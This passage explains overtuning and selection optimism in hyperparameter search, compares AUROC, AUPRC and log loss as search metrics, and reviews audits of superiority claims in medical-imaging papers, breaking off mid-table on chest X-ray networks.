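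| Configuration tried | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 21% |
| 14th | 17% | 18% |
| 60th | 16% | 19% |

The search ends with the 60th configuration, which is 1 point worse on the test set than the 14th, so the overtuning is 1 point. Relative overtuning is this difference divided by the largest improvement over the first configuration, here 1 / (21 − 18) = 0.33. A value of 1 means that the whole improvement was lost, and a value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration.

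Selection regret is at least as large as overtuning, because it compares the final choice with every configuration tried, including good ones that never led on the validation set. Schneider and colleagues call the gap between validation and test error "meta-overfitting". This gap corresponds to selection optimism and is 3 points here.

Relative overtuning has been computed for seven published collections of search results, which covered many datasets and learning algorithms. All the searches tried configurations at random or from a fixed grid.

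| Relative overtuning | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| None | about 60% |
| Below 0.1 | 70% |
| Below 1 | 90% |
| Above 1 (worse than the first configuration) | about 10% |

These shares exclude the searches, about 38.5% of the total, in which no front-runner beat the first configuration by at least 0.001 on the test set, because the ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. The excluded group contains every search whose first configuration was the best front-runner, including any in which tuning only worsened test performance. The 10% with severe overtuning are therefore about 6% of all searches, but the share of all searches that ended below their starting point could be much higher.

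Noise in the test scores, by contrast, tends to inflate measured overtuning. The measure compares the final choice with the lowest of several estimated test errors, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Some of the measured overtuning is therefore selection optimism. If two configurations disagree on 2% of 5,000 test cases, the gap between their test errors has a standard error of 0.2 points, twice the 0.1-point threshold for including a search.

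One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in more than half of their searches and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

### Which searches overtune

One of those two collections came from a designed experiment, so Schneider and colleagues could separate the causes. The experiment covered every combination of four learning algorithms, three metrics, four validation schemes and three data sizes (500, 1,000 and 5,000 cases for training and validation together). They ran each combination ten times on each of ten datasets, for a total of 14,400 searches, each trying 500 random configurations. They retrained the selected configurations on all the training and validation data and scored them on 5,000 separate cases.

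The learning algorithms were the elastic net (a linear model with penalties on its coefficients), a small neural network, and XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees. The table gives estimates from Schneider and colleagues' regression models. The baseline is an elastic net tuned for accuracy on 500 cases with a single 80/20 holdout. Its estimated optimism is 3.0 points and its estimated regret is 1.1 points. Each row changes one factor from this baseline.

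| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Optimism (points) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Neural network | × 3.3 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| CatBoost | × 5.0 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Five random holdouts | × 0.77 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, five times | × 0.62 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
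| 1,000 cases | × 0.76 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| 5,000 cases | × 0.53 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

The models assume that the effects add up, which is only roughly true. For example, adding the effects of using 5,000 cases and repeated cross-validation would give a negative regret, which is impossible. The table is a guide to the direction and approximate size of each effect.

Log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, raised the odds of overtuning by a quarter compared with accuracy, but when overtuning occurred, its relative size was less than half that under accuracy. Overtuning was probably less frequent with accuracy because accuracy takes few distinct values on a small validation set. Many configurations tie, so the best configuration found so far is replaced less often, and there are fewer chances to replace it with one that performs worse on new data.

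Flexible algorithms overtuned more often than the elastic net. When overtuning occurred, its relative size was about 15 times as large for CatBoost as for the elastic net. Some of that difference may come from the measure. Schneider and colleagues warn that relative size can overstate the problem when tuning can improve performance only slightly, because a small loss is then a large share of that improvement.

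The odds of overtuning rose with the number of configurations tried and levelled off after about 380 of the 500. One would expect this levelling off because the expected maximum grows slowly.

Searches that learn from earlier results performed about as well as random search or slightly better. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, which fit a model to the scores so far and use it to pick the next configuration. With 250 configurations scored by AUROC, the optimisers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. HEBO reduced regret by 0.2 points compared with random search, and SMAC3 made no clear difference.

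### Steadier validation scores

The table shows that repeated cross-validation reliably reduces overtuning, optimism and regret together, but it takes much more compute. For 500 configurations, a single holdout trains 500 models, 5-fold cross-validation trains 2,500, and five repetitions of 5-fold cross-validation train 12,500. Most of the benefit comes from moving from a holdout to 5-fold cross-validation, which reduces regret by about 0.6 points. The four further repetitions remove only split noise and reduce regret by about 0.15 points more.

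In a standard search, every configuration uses the same division into training and validation cases. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, drew a new division for each configuration, which requires no extra training. They found that this can improve generalization, even though sharing the validation cases lets chance effects common to all configurations cancel, as in a paired comparison.

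The argument for evaluating all configurations on the same validation set is strongest when sampling error shifts all their scores by a similar amount. In a hyperparameter search, neighbouring configurations make similar errors but distant ones may not, so an unrepresentative validation set can make a whole region of mediocre configurations look better than the good region. If each configuration gets a new split, sampling error varies within the good region, and at least one configuration there is likely to score well.

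Nagler and colleagues derived the large-sample effect of reshuffling the splits. With a 20% holdout, reshuffling cuts the correlation between two configurations' validation errors to a fifth of its value under a fixed split. With 5-fold cross-validation it leaves the correlation unchanged, because every case is used for validation once however the folds are drawn. Lower correlation raises the chance that a bad configuration wins by luck, but also the chance that one of the good ones does. In their simulations, reshuffling helped when many configurations were nearly as good as the best and the noise differed between neighbouring configurations. It hurt when neighbouring configurations shared most of their noise, or when the best configuration was clearly better than the rest.

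The same study ran the 14,400 searches and also ran reshuffled versions of them. For AUROC, a reshuffled holdout found configurations about as good as those from standard 5-fold cross-validation, using a fifth of the training. HEBO and SMAC3 also benefited strongly from reshuffling. Reshuffling had little effect on cross-validation, as the theory predicts, and for log loss on small samples it usually made the result worse.

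Schneider and colleagues confirm the benefit for a holdout scored by AUROC, where reshuffling reduced regret by 0.6 points. Across all metrics and validation schemes, however, it slightly increased overtuning. It also raised the optimism of the winning score by 5.5 points in the AUROC holdout setting, because the candidates' scores no longer share the same sampling error. A team that reshuffles needs another way to estimate the final model's performance.

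### Stopping early and holding cases back

Cawley and Talbot's curves suggest that a search should stop before the true error starts to rise, but a team cannot observe the true error. Schneider and colleagues tested a published rule that stops a Bayesian optimiser when the expected remaining improvement is small compared with the noise in the cross-validation score. In searches by HEBO with 5-fold cross-validation and AUROC, the rule reduced the size of relative overtuning by about a quarter. The gain was modest partly because cross-validation and HEBO had already reduced overtuning.

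Early stopping saves computation but can end a search before it finds a better configuration. The stopping rule also depends on an estimate of the variance of the cross-validation score, and no estimator of that variance is unbiased in general.

A separate selection set is a group of cases held out of the search and used to choose among the configurations that scored best in it. The search does not inflate scores on these cases, but it has less data. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, who tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that a selection set made the final models worse.

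*Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data* describes a method that sometimes selects a configuration other than the top-scoring one and needs no extra cases. According to Schneider and colleagues, it is too cautious when the scores contain little noise. It also requires a metric that averages over individual cases, which rules out AUROC, and configurations drawn independently, which rules out Bayesian optimisers.

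Cawley and Talbot suggest other approaches, such as adding a penalty on extreme settings to the selection score, averaging several good settings, or using a method with little to tune, like a random forest. Schneider and colleagues find the penalty difficult to apply to modern algorithms because it is often unclear which settings make a model more complex.

### Choosing by the test score

Some researchers skip the validation set and pick the configuration with the best test score. Roth measured the effect of this on 2,047 real datasets, using a pool of 19 configurations (nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees). One procedure took a random subset of the pool and reported its best test AUROC. The comparison procedure picked one configuration at random and reported its cross-validated AUROC.

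| Configurations compared | Average difference in AUROC | Datasets with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% |

Some of the 0.040 for ten configurations is real improvement rather than optimism. A random forest is often truly better than a single decision tree, so the best of ten is usually a better model than one picked at random. A search using only validation data would have found much of that improvement.

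The first row has only one configuration, so there is nothing to select and the average difference should be zero. Roth attributes the −0.021 to noise, but it is about 25 standard errors from zero. The two procedures must differ in some other way, which probably affects the other rows too.

Roth tried to separate noise from real quality by also reporting the best of ten random seeds. If seeds add only random variation in training, the whole gain from choosing the best one is optimistic bias. The table shows the gains from hyperparameter search and from seed selection at each sample size, using datasets large enough for that size.

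| Cases | Best of 10 configurations | Best of 10 seeds | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 232 |
| 200 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 239 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 239 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 239 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 152 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 94 |

With 100,000 cases, sampling noise is tiny, so the remaining 0.035 must come almost entirely from real differences between algorithms. For datasets of about 2,000 cases, Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain from choosing among configurations is noise.

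That estimate is doubtful. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so going from 2,000 to 5,000 cases should lower the seed gain from 0.059 to about 0.037, but it fell to 0.007. The larger sizes use a different group of datasets, which may explain part of the drop. A second experiment by Roth, on 1,965 datasets, found a much smaller seed gain:

| Seeds compared | Gain in AUROC, random forest | Gain ÷ expected maximum m(K) |
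|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0103 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.0104 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.0107 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.0107 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.0104 |

The last column is nearly constant, which shows that the gains follow the formula for equally good models, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0105. The gain was zero for logistic regression because its training does not depend on the seed. In the first experiment, the average gain from ten seeds was 0.045, almost three times the 0.016 here. If 0.016 is right, the share of the 0.040 due to noise under Roth's method would be closer to 40% than 90%.

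### Correcting the winner's score without retraining

A team that wants an honest score for its winner, but can't afford nested cross-validation, can use bootstrap bias correction (BBC). The method reuses predictions that the search has already produced. Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, describe it as follows:

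1. Cross-validate every configuration and store its predictions in a table, with a row for each case and a column for each configuration. Every prediction comes from a model that did not train on that case.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample of the rows and find the configuration that scores best on it.
3. Score that configuration on the rows that the resample left out, which played no part in choosing it.
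4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The average score is the corrected estimate, and percentiles of the scores give a confidence interval.

BBC corrects optimism but leaves regret unchanged, because the final model is still the original winner, trained on all the data. BBC-F, a variant by Paraschakis and colleagues, first computes each configuration's score on each fold and then resamples whole folds. In their timing tests, it was 10 to 100 times faster than BBC.

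They tested one-sided 95% intervals for AUROC, which give only a lower limit, on 11 real datasets. They drew training sets of 50 or 500 cases, ran ten-fold cross-validation on 766 configurations, and estimated the winning configuration's true AUROC from the remaining cases. They repeated this 100 times per dataset. The naive bootstrap in the table resamples only the winning configuration's predictions, so it does not account for the selection among the 766.

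| Training cases | BBC coverage | BBC-F coverage | Naive bootstrap coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% to 97% | 90% to 95% | 28% to 44% |
| 500 | 92% to 100% | 93% to 99% | 59% to 90% |

The ranges are across datasets. With 100 repetitions, if a method's true coverage is 95%, its measured coverage will usually fall between 91% and 99%, so BBC's results are consistent with its target on every dataset. The naive bootstrap's coverage was below target on every dataset it could handle, though the shortfall was smaller with 500 cases.

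BBC's intervals were wider than necessary in simulations, where their coverage was 97% to 100%. This is roughly what we would expect, because BBC computes its scores on only the 37% or so of cases left out of each resample. These scores vary about 1.3 times as much as scores on whole datasets vary between datasets, and an interval 1.3 times as long as necessary on one side would have a coverage of about 98%. Small datasets also make the intervals wide. On four of the five datasets with 50 training cases, BBC's lower limit was on average 0.13 to 0.24 below the true AUROC.

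The same study gives further evidence that holding cases back for evaluation can lead to choosing a worse model. Several competing interval methods divide the data into one part for choosing the model and another for evaluating it. On the real datasets, the models they chose had an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.857 for those chosen by ordinary cross-validation on all the cases.

Paraschakis and colleagues tested only AUROC on two-class problems. Three of the four researchers work for the company that sells the automated search tool used in the real-data experiments, though they have published the code and predictions. BBC-F resamples folds, so it needs enough of them, and ten rows of fold scores carry less information than 500 rows of predictions.

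Both versions assume that the team fixed the list of configurations before the search, as in grid search or random search. A Bayesian optimiser chooses later configurations using the scores of earlier ones on all the cases, so the cases left out in step 3 have already influenced which configurations were tried. Paraschakis and colleagues do not know how much bias this adds. Nested cross-validation avoids the problem because it reruns the whole search without the held-out fold.

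## Experiments on searching with AUROC or AUPRC

When positives are rare, teams often choose between AUROC and AUPRC to rank the candidates in a hyperparameter search. If the validation set is small, they need to know which metric is more likely to give the better of two similar models the higher score.

How well AUROC or AUPRC distinguishes models depends on how large the metric's noise is compared with how much the metric changes when a model improves. The standard errors alone don't show which metric distinguishes models better, because the two have different scales. Dividing every AUROC by ten would make its standard error ten times smaller without making any two models easier to tell apart.

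### Resolving power

Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, compares metrics on that basis. The name comes from microscopes, whose resolving power is the ability to show two close points as separate. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the distributions of scores for positives and negatives, the prevalence and the number of cases.
2. Raise the positives' scores in small steps to create a series of better and better classifiers, and compute the true value of each metric at every step. Plotting one metric against another gives a "signal curve".
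3. Pick one classifier from the series, draw thousands of random test sets, and find the range that holds the middle 95% of each metric's values.
4. Use the signal curve to translate each range to a common scale, and compare the widths.

Beam uses AUROC as the common scale and defines resolving power as 1 divided by the translated width. The table shows the result for 69,973 hospital records of patients with diabetes, about 9% of which ended in readmission within 30 days. The scores came from a logistic regression.

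| Metric | Middle 95% of values | Width | Width on the AUROC scale | Resolving power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.6391 to 0.6535 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 69 |
| AUPRC | 0.1601 to 0.1732 | 0.0131 | 0.0250 | 40 |

AUPRC has a narrower range than AUROC in raw units, but it rises only about half as fast when the positives' scores increase. When both ranges are converted to the equivalent change in those scores, AUPRC's is 74% wider. A team using AUPRC would therefore need about three times as many cases (1.74²) to tell models apart as well as a team using AUROC.

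Comparing the two widths on the AUROC scale does not favour AUROC. When the ranges are narrow enough for the signal curve to be almost straight, a different scale would multiply both widths by the same factor.

### Simulated scores

Beam also ran the method on simulated scores. The scores of negatives followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and those of positives followed the same distribution shifted upward, by 0.54 for an AUROC of 0.65 and by 2.33 for an AUROC of 0.95. Beam drew 10,000 test sets of 10,000 cases for each combination of four AUROCs (0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95) and seven prevalences from 1% to 50%.

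For models with an AUROC of 0.85 or less, AUPRC had the wider translated range at every prevalence, usually by about 10%. The gap reached about 30% for the weakest model at 1% prevalence. AUPRC had the narrower range only for the model with an AUROC of 0.95, and only at a prevalence of 20% or less. Test sets of 1,000 and 100,000 cases gave nearly the same pattern. Offsetting a range 10% wider takes about 21% more cases, and offsetting one 30% wider takes about 69% more.

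AUPRC does better with excellent models because its signal curve is steeper there. At 1% prevalence, these distributions give an AUPRC of about 0.02 at an AUROC of 0.65, 0.04 at 0.75, 0.11 at 0.85 and 0.40 at 0.95. A weak model's top-ranked cases are nearly all negatives, even after a modest improvement. At 50% prevalence the two metrics have almost the same value for every model, so they differ almost entirely in noise.

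The simulated figures are only a rough guide to real data. For a model with an AUROC of 0.65 and a prevalence near 10%, they suggest that AUPRC has a disadvantage of around 10%, but its disadvantage on the readmission data was 74%. The real scores did not follow bell curves, and many patients of both classes had scores bunched at the low end.

The ranges also describe a single model's score, but a search compares models on the same cases, so much of the noise cancels. Beam's ratios apply to such comparisons only if the errors in two candidates' scores are about as strongly correlated for AUPRC as for AUROC.

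### A search on the readmission data

Beam then tested whether searching with the metric that has more resolving power finds better models. Each trial randomly split the readmission records into 15% for training, 5% for validation and 80% for testing. The search tried six random settings of XGBoost, varying the learning rate and the number of trees. One copy of the search picked the setting with the best validation AUROC, and the other picked the one with the best validation AUPRC.

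AUROC had the higher estimated resolving power in 499 of 500 trials, and Beam left out the one exception. The two metrics picked the same model in 281 of the remaining trials and different models in 218. The table shows the average test scores in those 218.

| Test metric | Model picked by AUROC | Model picked by AUPRC | Trials in which AUROC picked the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.6205 | 0.6168 | 146 (67%) |
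| AUPRC | 0.1495 | 0.1478 | 134 (61%) |

The model picked by AUROC was therefore better on average, even when measured by AUPRC, but the gains were only 0.0037 in AUROC and 0.0017 in AUPRC. Averaged over all 499 trials, including those in which the choice of metric made no difference, the gains were about 0.0016 and 0.0007.

Beam reports both gains as significant at the 5% level, but the trials are not independent because they all reuse the same records. An average record appears in 25 validation sets and 400 test sets. The result is good evidence about these records and this small search, but much weaker evidence about other hospitals, other algorithms or larger searches. It also covers only a weak model, for which the theory predicts that AUROC will do better, so it does not show whether AUPRC is the better guide among excellent models for rare outcomes.

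The theory's second step is another weak point because it assumes that a model improves by giving every positive a slightly higher score. Tuning might instead mostly reorder the top of the ranking, and AUPRC would then respond more strongly than the signal curve predicts. Beam accepts that a modest disadvantage for AUPRC could disappear if models improve in a different way. The choice of metric also does not matter if the candidates differ so much that both metrics favor the same one, or so little that any candidate would do.

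### The dispute over rare outcomes

The usual argument for AUPRC is about what it measures. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8. One ranked many more positives at the very top, which is what matters to a laboratory that can only follow up a few candidates, and it had the higher AUPRC. They analysed only the evaluation of a final model and excluded the choice between models during training, though people often cite the paper as general advice.

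Their re-analysis of tools that search for microRNA genes shows what can happen when someone uses the metrics to choose. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,444 other candidates:

| Tool | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |

The classifiers rank in opposite order on the two metrics, but the data support the AUROC gap more strongly. That gap is about 3.4 standard errors by the Hanley–McNeil formula, while the AUPRC gap is about 1.4 by the approximate formula that treats AUPRC as a proportion of the 111 positives. Neither calculation accounts for the classifiers being tested on the same examples. MiRFinder may really be better at the top of the ranking, but 111 positives are too few to be confident of it.

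McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping a positive with the negative ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the swap happens, but raises AUPRC more the higher up it is. In the earlier example with positives in places 1, 2, 4, 7 and 20 out of 105, moving the third positive up one place raises average precision from 0.71 to 0.76, while moving the last positive up one place raises it by less than 0.003. Each move adds 0.002 to AUROC.

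McDermott and colleagues would choose a search metric by how the model will be used, not by how rare the positives are. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top-ranked cases will be used, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main worry, as in cancer screening, because the mistakes that matter there are further down the ranking. They also recommend it when the model's use is not yet known.

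A separate objection to AUPRC applies when a population contains groups with different prevalences. High scores come mostly from the high-prevalence group, so a search by AUPRC tends to improve the ranking within that group. In one simulation, the groups had prevalences of 5% and 1%, and an optimiser repeatedly kept the best of 15 random reshufflings of the ranking. Selecting by AUPRC made the AUROC of the low-prevalence group worse, while selecting by AUROC improved both groups. Each group had only 100 cases, so the low-prevalence group had about one positive per dataset, and the results were averaged over only 20 datasets.

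The effect was mild on real data. McDermott and colleagues tuned XGBoost on four public datasets, with 50 random configurations per search, and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The bias towards the high-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905), but that correlation is based on only eight points.

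Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier. Their simulations at prevalences of 1%, 10% and 50% confirm that AUPRC depends on prevalence and AUROC does not. This has little bearing on a search, where all the candidates are scored on the same cases and prevalence is therefore constant. Richardson and colleagues themselves call the precision-recall curve highly informative for comparing classifiers on one dataset.

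For users who care about the top of the ranking, they suggest a partial AUROC, computed only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%. It separated the two classifiers that had equal AUROCs. Van Calster and colleagues object that both partial AUROC and AUPRC mix a model's ability to rank cases with an unstated judgement about how harmful each type of error is. They would report the AUROC and measure usefulness separately, with a net benefit calculation that makes this judgement explicit. In a search, the partial AUROC is also less precise because it ignores most of the negatives.

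Richardson and colleagues also compared two models that predict which parts of an antibody bind to a target. The better model led by 0.09 in AUPRC (0.74 to 0.65) but only 0.02 in AUROC (0.89 to 0.87). They warn that the two differences are not comparable, so the larger gap does not show that AUPRC is the more sensitive metric. A larger gap helps a team choose between models only if it is also larger relative to its noise. Raw standard errors cannot be compared for the same reason.

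Published advice does not yet reflect these arguments. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls AUROC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, and *Super Learner* (2026), a tutorial on combining models, repeats a recommendation to optimise AUROC for balanced outcomes and AUPRC for unbalanced ones. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for unbalanced data, and 167 of them cited nothing to support the claim.

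### Searching with one metric and reporting another

A team that cares about AUPRC can still choose a model by AUROC and then report that model's AUPRC on fresh test cases. Beam recommends this for most settings, provided that the assumptions about scores and improvement hold.

The bell-curve model of selection shows when this pays. Suppose the true values of the reporting metric vary between candidates with standard deviation t. Let c be the correlation, across candidates, between the true values of the search metric and those of the reporting metric. With the reliability of the search metric's scores and the expected maximum m(K) defined as before, the winner's expected gain over an average candidate, measured in the reporting metric, is

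gain = t × m(K) × c × √reliability

Searching with the reporting metric itself makes c equal to 1, but its reliability may be low.

Suppose that on a small validation set AUPRC has a reliability of 0.2, and another metric has a reliability of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 with AUPRC. Searching with AUPRC achieves √0.2, or 45%, of the gain from a perfect search, and searching with the other metric achieves 0.9 × √0.3, or 49%. With ten times as many cases, the figures become 85% and 81%. A substitute metric can therefore be better than AUPRC for searching on a small validation set but worse on a large one.

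Log loss is a natural candidate for the substitute metric. It is a strictly proper score, meaning that on average only the true probabilities achieve the best value. Van Calster and colleagues consider such scores useful for comparing models on the same data. Log loss also changes whenever any predicted probability changes, whereas AUROC can move only in steps of 1/144 in a validation fold with 4 positives and 36 negatives. For this reason, *Combined Pruning for Nested Cross-Validation to Accelerate Automated Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) uses log loss for searches on very small samples.

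In the most direct experiment, Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (*Classifier Loss Under Metric Uncertainty*, 2007) trained about 2,000 models of ten types on each of 11 problems, with 4,000 training cases. They picked the best model by one metric on a selection set of 100 to 1,000 cases, then used separate test data to measure the selection regret, which is how far that model fell short of the best available model on another metric. They did this for nine metrics, including accuracy, F-score, AUROC, average precision and log loss, and repeated it five times.

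With 100 or 200 selection cases, choosing by log loss gave the lowest regret for all nine reporting metrics. Choosing by accuracy was worse than choosing by log loss even when accuracy was the goal. With 500 cases, AUROC did as well as log loss on average, and with 1,000 cases most of the metrics performed similarly. When F-score was the goal, choosing by F-score was best except on small selection sets, because the models with the best F-scores often differed from those that did best on the other metrics. When average precision was the goal, choosing by AUROC did as well as choosing by average precision or slightly better, which agrees with Beam's result on readmissions.

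*Better by Default* (2024), a benchmark of models for tabular data, similarly reports that stopping training at the best log loss generally gave a higher AUROC than stopping at the lowest classification error. This fits the results of Schneider and colleagues, who saw milder, though more frequent, overtuning under log loss.

### Where log loss goes wrong

Log loss is a good search metric only if the models' probabilities are reasonable. Skalak and colleagues first adjusted every model's outputs with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities. They fitted it on 1,000 extra cases, which a team with only 100 validation cases would not have. They got similar results with models whose probabilities were accurate without the adjustment, but selection was worse when the candidates included both well and badly calibrated models.

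Rare outcomes make the problem more serious. At 1% prevalence, a useless model that gives everyone a 1% risk has a log loss of 0.056. A model that ranks patients perfectly but gives the healthy ones a 20% risk has a log loss of at least 0.22, so a search by log loss would choose the useless model. Recalibration would fix the better model's probabilities without changing its ranking. In *Behavior of Hyper-Parameters for Selected Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), heavily penalised neural networks gave nearly constant predictions on data with 1% and 3% positives and could barely rank cases, but their log loss looked low.

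One confident mistake can also dominate the log loss. If a model gives a probability of 0.9999 to a case that turns out negative, that case adds 0.09 to the average over 100 cases. *The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (2021) reports that the log-likelihood often exploded in cross-validation for this reason. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper, and a single case can add at most 0.01 to it over 100 cases.

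A search metric can also measure the wrong thing, which more data will not fix. In *Beyond validation loss*, Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026) tuned a classifier that detects clotted blood in images from a test for the parasite *Loa loa*. Each patient supplies seven images, and the device must give one answer per patient. Across the settings they tried, AUROC computed over images had no visible correlation with AUROC computed over patients, so c in the formula was close to zero. Tuning by the image-level metric gave a clearly worse patient-level ROC curve.

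In a second experiment, they trained a neural network for 40 rounds to recognise twin pregnancies in ultrasound videos. The validation loss was best at round 22 and AUROC levelled off at about round 20, but sensitivity at 90% specificity, the level the clinic required, kept improving until round 29.

Both experiments evaluated the models on the same validation data used to choose them, so selection optimism favored the metric that drove the search. The ultrasound result shows that the metrics gave different stopping points, but a separate test set would be needed to show that the later model is better for new patients. The mismatch in the blood test is more convincing, because an average over images and a decision about a patient are different quantities regardless of the number of cases.

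## Published comparisons and leaderboards, checked afterwards

Published comparisons usually give each model's score, with the highest in bold, but seldom include the case-by-case results that a paired test needs. Several groups have re-examined published comparisons to estimate how many of the claimed improvements the test sets could support.

### Claims of superiority at a medical-imaging conference

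Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 were about classification and 221 about segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure such as a tumour. Segmentation papers mostly report the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 to 1. More than 80% of the 347 papers claimed to outperform earlier methods.

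| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that ran a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median gap between the two best methods | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |
| Papers with enough detail for the calculation below | 43 | 131 |
| False-claim probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| False-claim probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The false-claim probability is the chance, given the reported results, that the second-ranked method is truly as good as the first or better. It can't exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher. The 86% is therefore the share of papers with weak evidence (37 of 43), and the share of claims that are actually false must be much lower. With only 43 papers, the 95% Wilson interval for the 86% runs from 73% to 93%.

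For classification, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the two reported accuracies and the size of the test set, and assume a value for the share of images that both methods classified correctly.
2. Subtract that share from each accuracy to get the number of images that only A got right (b) and the number that only B got right (c).
3. Start from a flat prior, which treats every combination of true probabilities as equally plausible, and update it with these counts.
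4. Draw many pairs of plausible values for the true rates of "only A right" and "only B right". The false-claim probability is the share of draws in which B's rate is at least as high as A's.

In the earlier example of two models with 86% and 85% accuracy on 500 cases, b was 25 and c was 20. The method gives a false-claim probability of 23%, half the p-value of 46% from McNemar's test. With a flat prior, the two calculations are nearly the same, except that this method counts errors in only one direction. A 5% cut-off is therefore more lenient than the usual 5% significance test.

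### Agreement borrowed from other data

The first step is the weak point, because papers almost never report how often two methods are right on the same images. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore measured this by running five network architectures on 12 medical imaging tasks of their own. The median was 67%, with quartiles of 47% and 83%. They assumed 67% for every MICCAI paper, or the nearest possible value where 67% was arithmetically impossible.

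For accurate models, that adjustment amounts to assuming that the two methods never miss the same image. Methods with accuracies of 86% and 85% are wrong on 14% and 15% of images, so under this assumption both are right on 71%, the lowest share possible. Real classifiers tend to fail together on blurred or atypical images, so the assumption exaggerates how much they disagree, and therefore the uncertainty in the gap between their accuracies. The table shows how the result for this example depends on the assumed agreement.

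| Images both methods get right | Only A right | Only B right | False-claim probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (the median, after adjustment) | 75 | 70 | 34% |
| 81% | 25 | 20 | 23% |
| 83% (upper quartile) | 15 | 10 | 16% |
| 85% (the maximum possible) | 5 | 0 | 1.6% |

Christodoulou and colleagues repeated their analysis with both quartiles and reached the same conclusions. This check is uninformative for the most accurate models. When both methods exceed about 92% accuracy, all three assumed values are below the possible minimum, so all three calculations use the same number.

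The assumption probably matters little for the typical paper. With a 1-point gap on 500 images, the false-claim probability falls below 5% only if B alone is right on at most one image, and two separately designed methods are unlikely to agree that closely. The exact figures of 86% and 58% are doubtful, but with better data on agreement, most of these papers would probably still have a false-claim probability above 5%.

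The flat prior errs in the other direction because it treats large and small true gaps as equally likely. If the reliability of a measured gap, as defined earlier for selection, is 0.5, a false-claim probability of 5% under the flat prior becomes about 12%. The calculation also leaves out any tuning on the test set, which Christodoulou and colleagues name as a common reason for exaggerated results.

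They estimate that when the observed gap in accuracy is 1 point, the test set must be at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to bring the probability of a false claim below 5%. A team needs more than twice as many images to be fairly sure of detecting a true 1-point gap, according to the power calculation given earlier.

An earlier audit by the same group, *Confidence Intervals Uncovered* (2024), covered the 221 segmentation papers. More than half did not assess the variability of their results, and only one gave a confidence interval. The group reconstructed the missing intervals by estimating each method's standard deviation from its mean Dice score, and checked this relationship on data from 56 past competitions. The median interval was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap between the two best methods. In more than 60% of the papers, the second-ranked method's score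 lay inside the top-ranked method's interval.

Like all overlap checks, that last comparison ignores the fact that both methods segmented the same images. The 2025 paper accounts for this pairing by assuming a correlation of 0.67 between two methods' Dice scores, again borrowed from other data, and arrives at 53%. Classification papers were hardly better at reporting, and none in the 2025 audit gave a standard deviation calculated on an independent test set.

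### Eight architectures on 618 chest X-rays

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) ran their own comparison in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*. They trained eight well-known image networks to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, using a popular public dataset, and scored them on the 618 images left in its official test set after removing duplicates. The bootstrap intervals extended about 0.02 either side of each AUROC. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a similar figure, 0.016 for an AUROC of 0.95.

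All eight networks were pretrained on other images. In one version of the experiment, Vangala and colleagues froze those weights and trained only the final layer. In the other, they fine-tuned each whole network three times, using a different seed each time.

| Network | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
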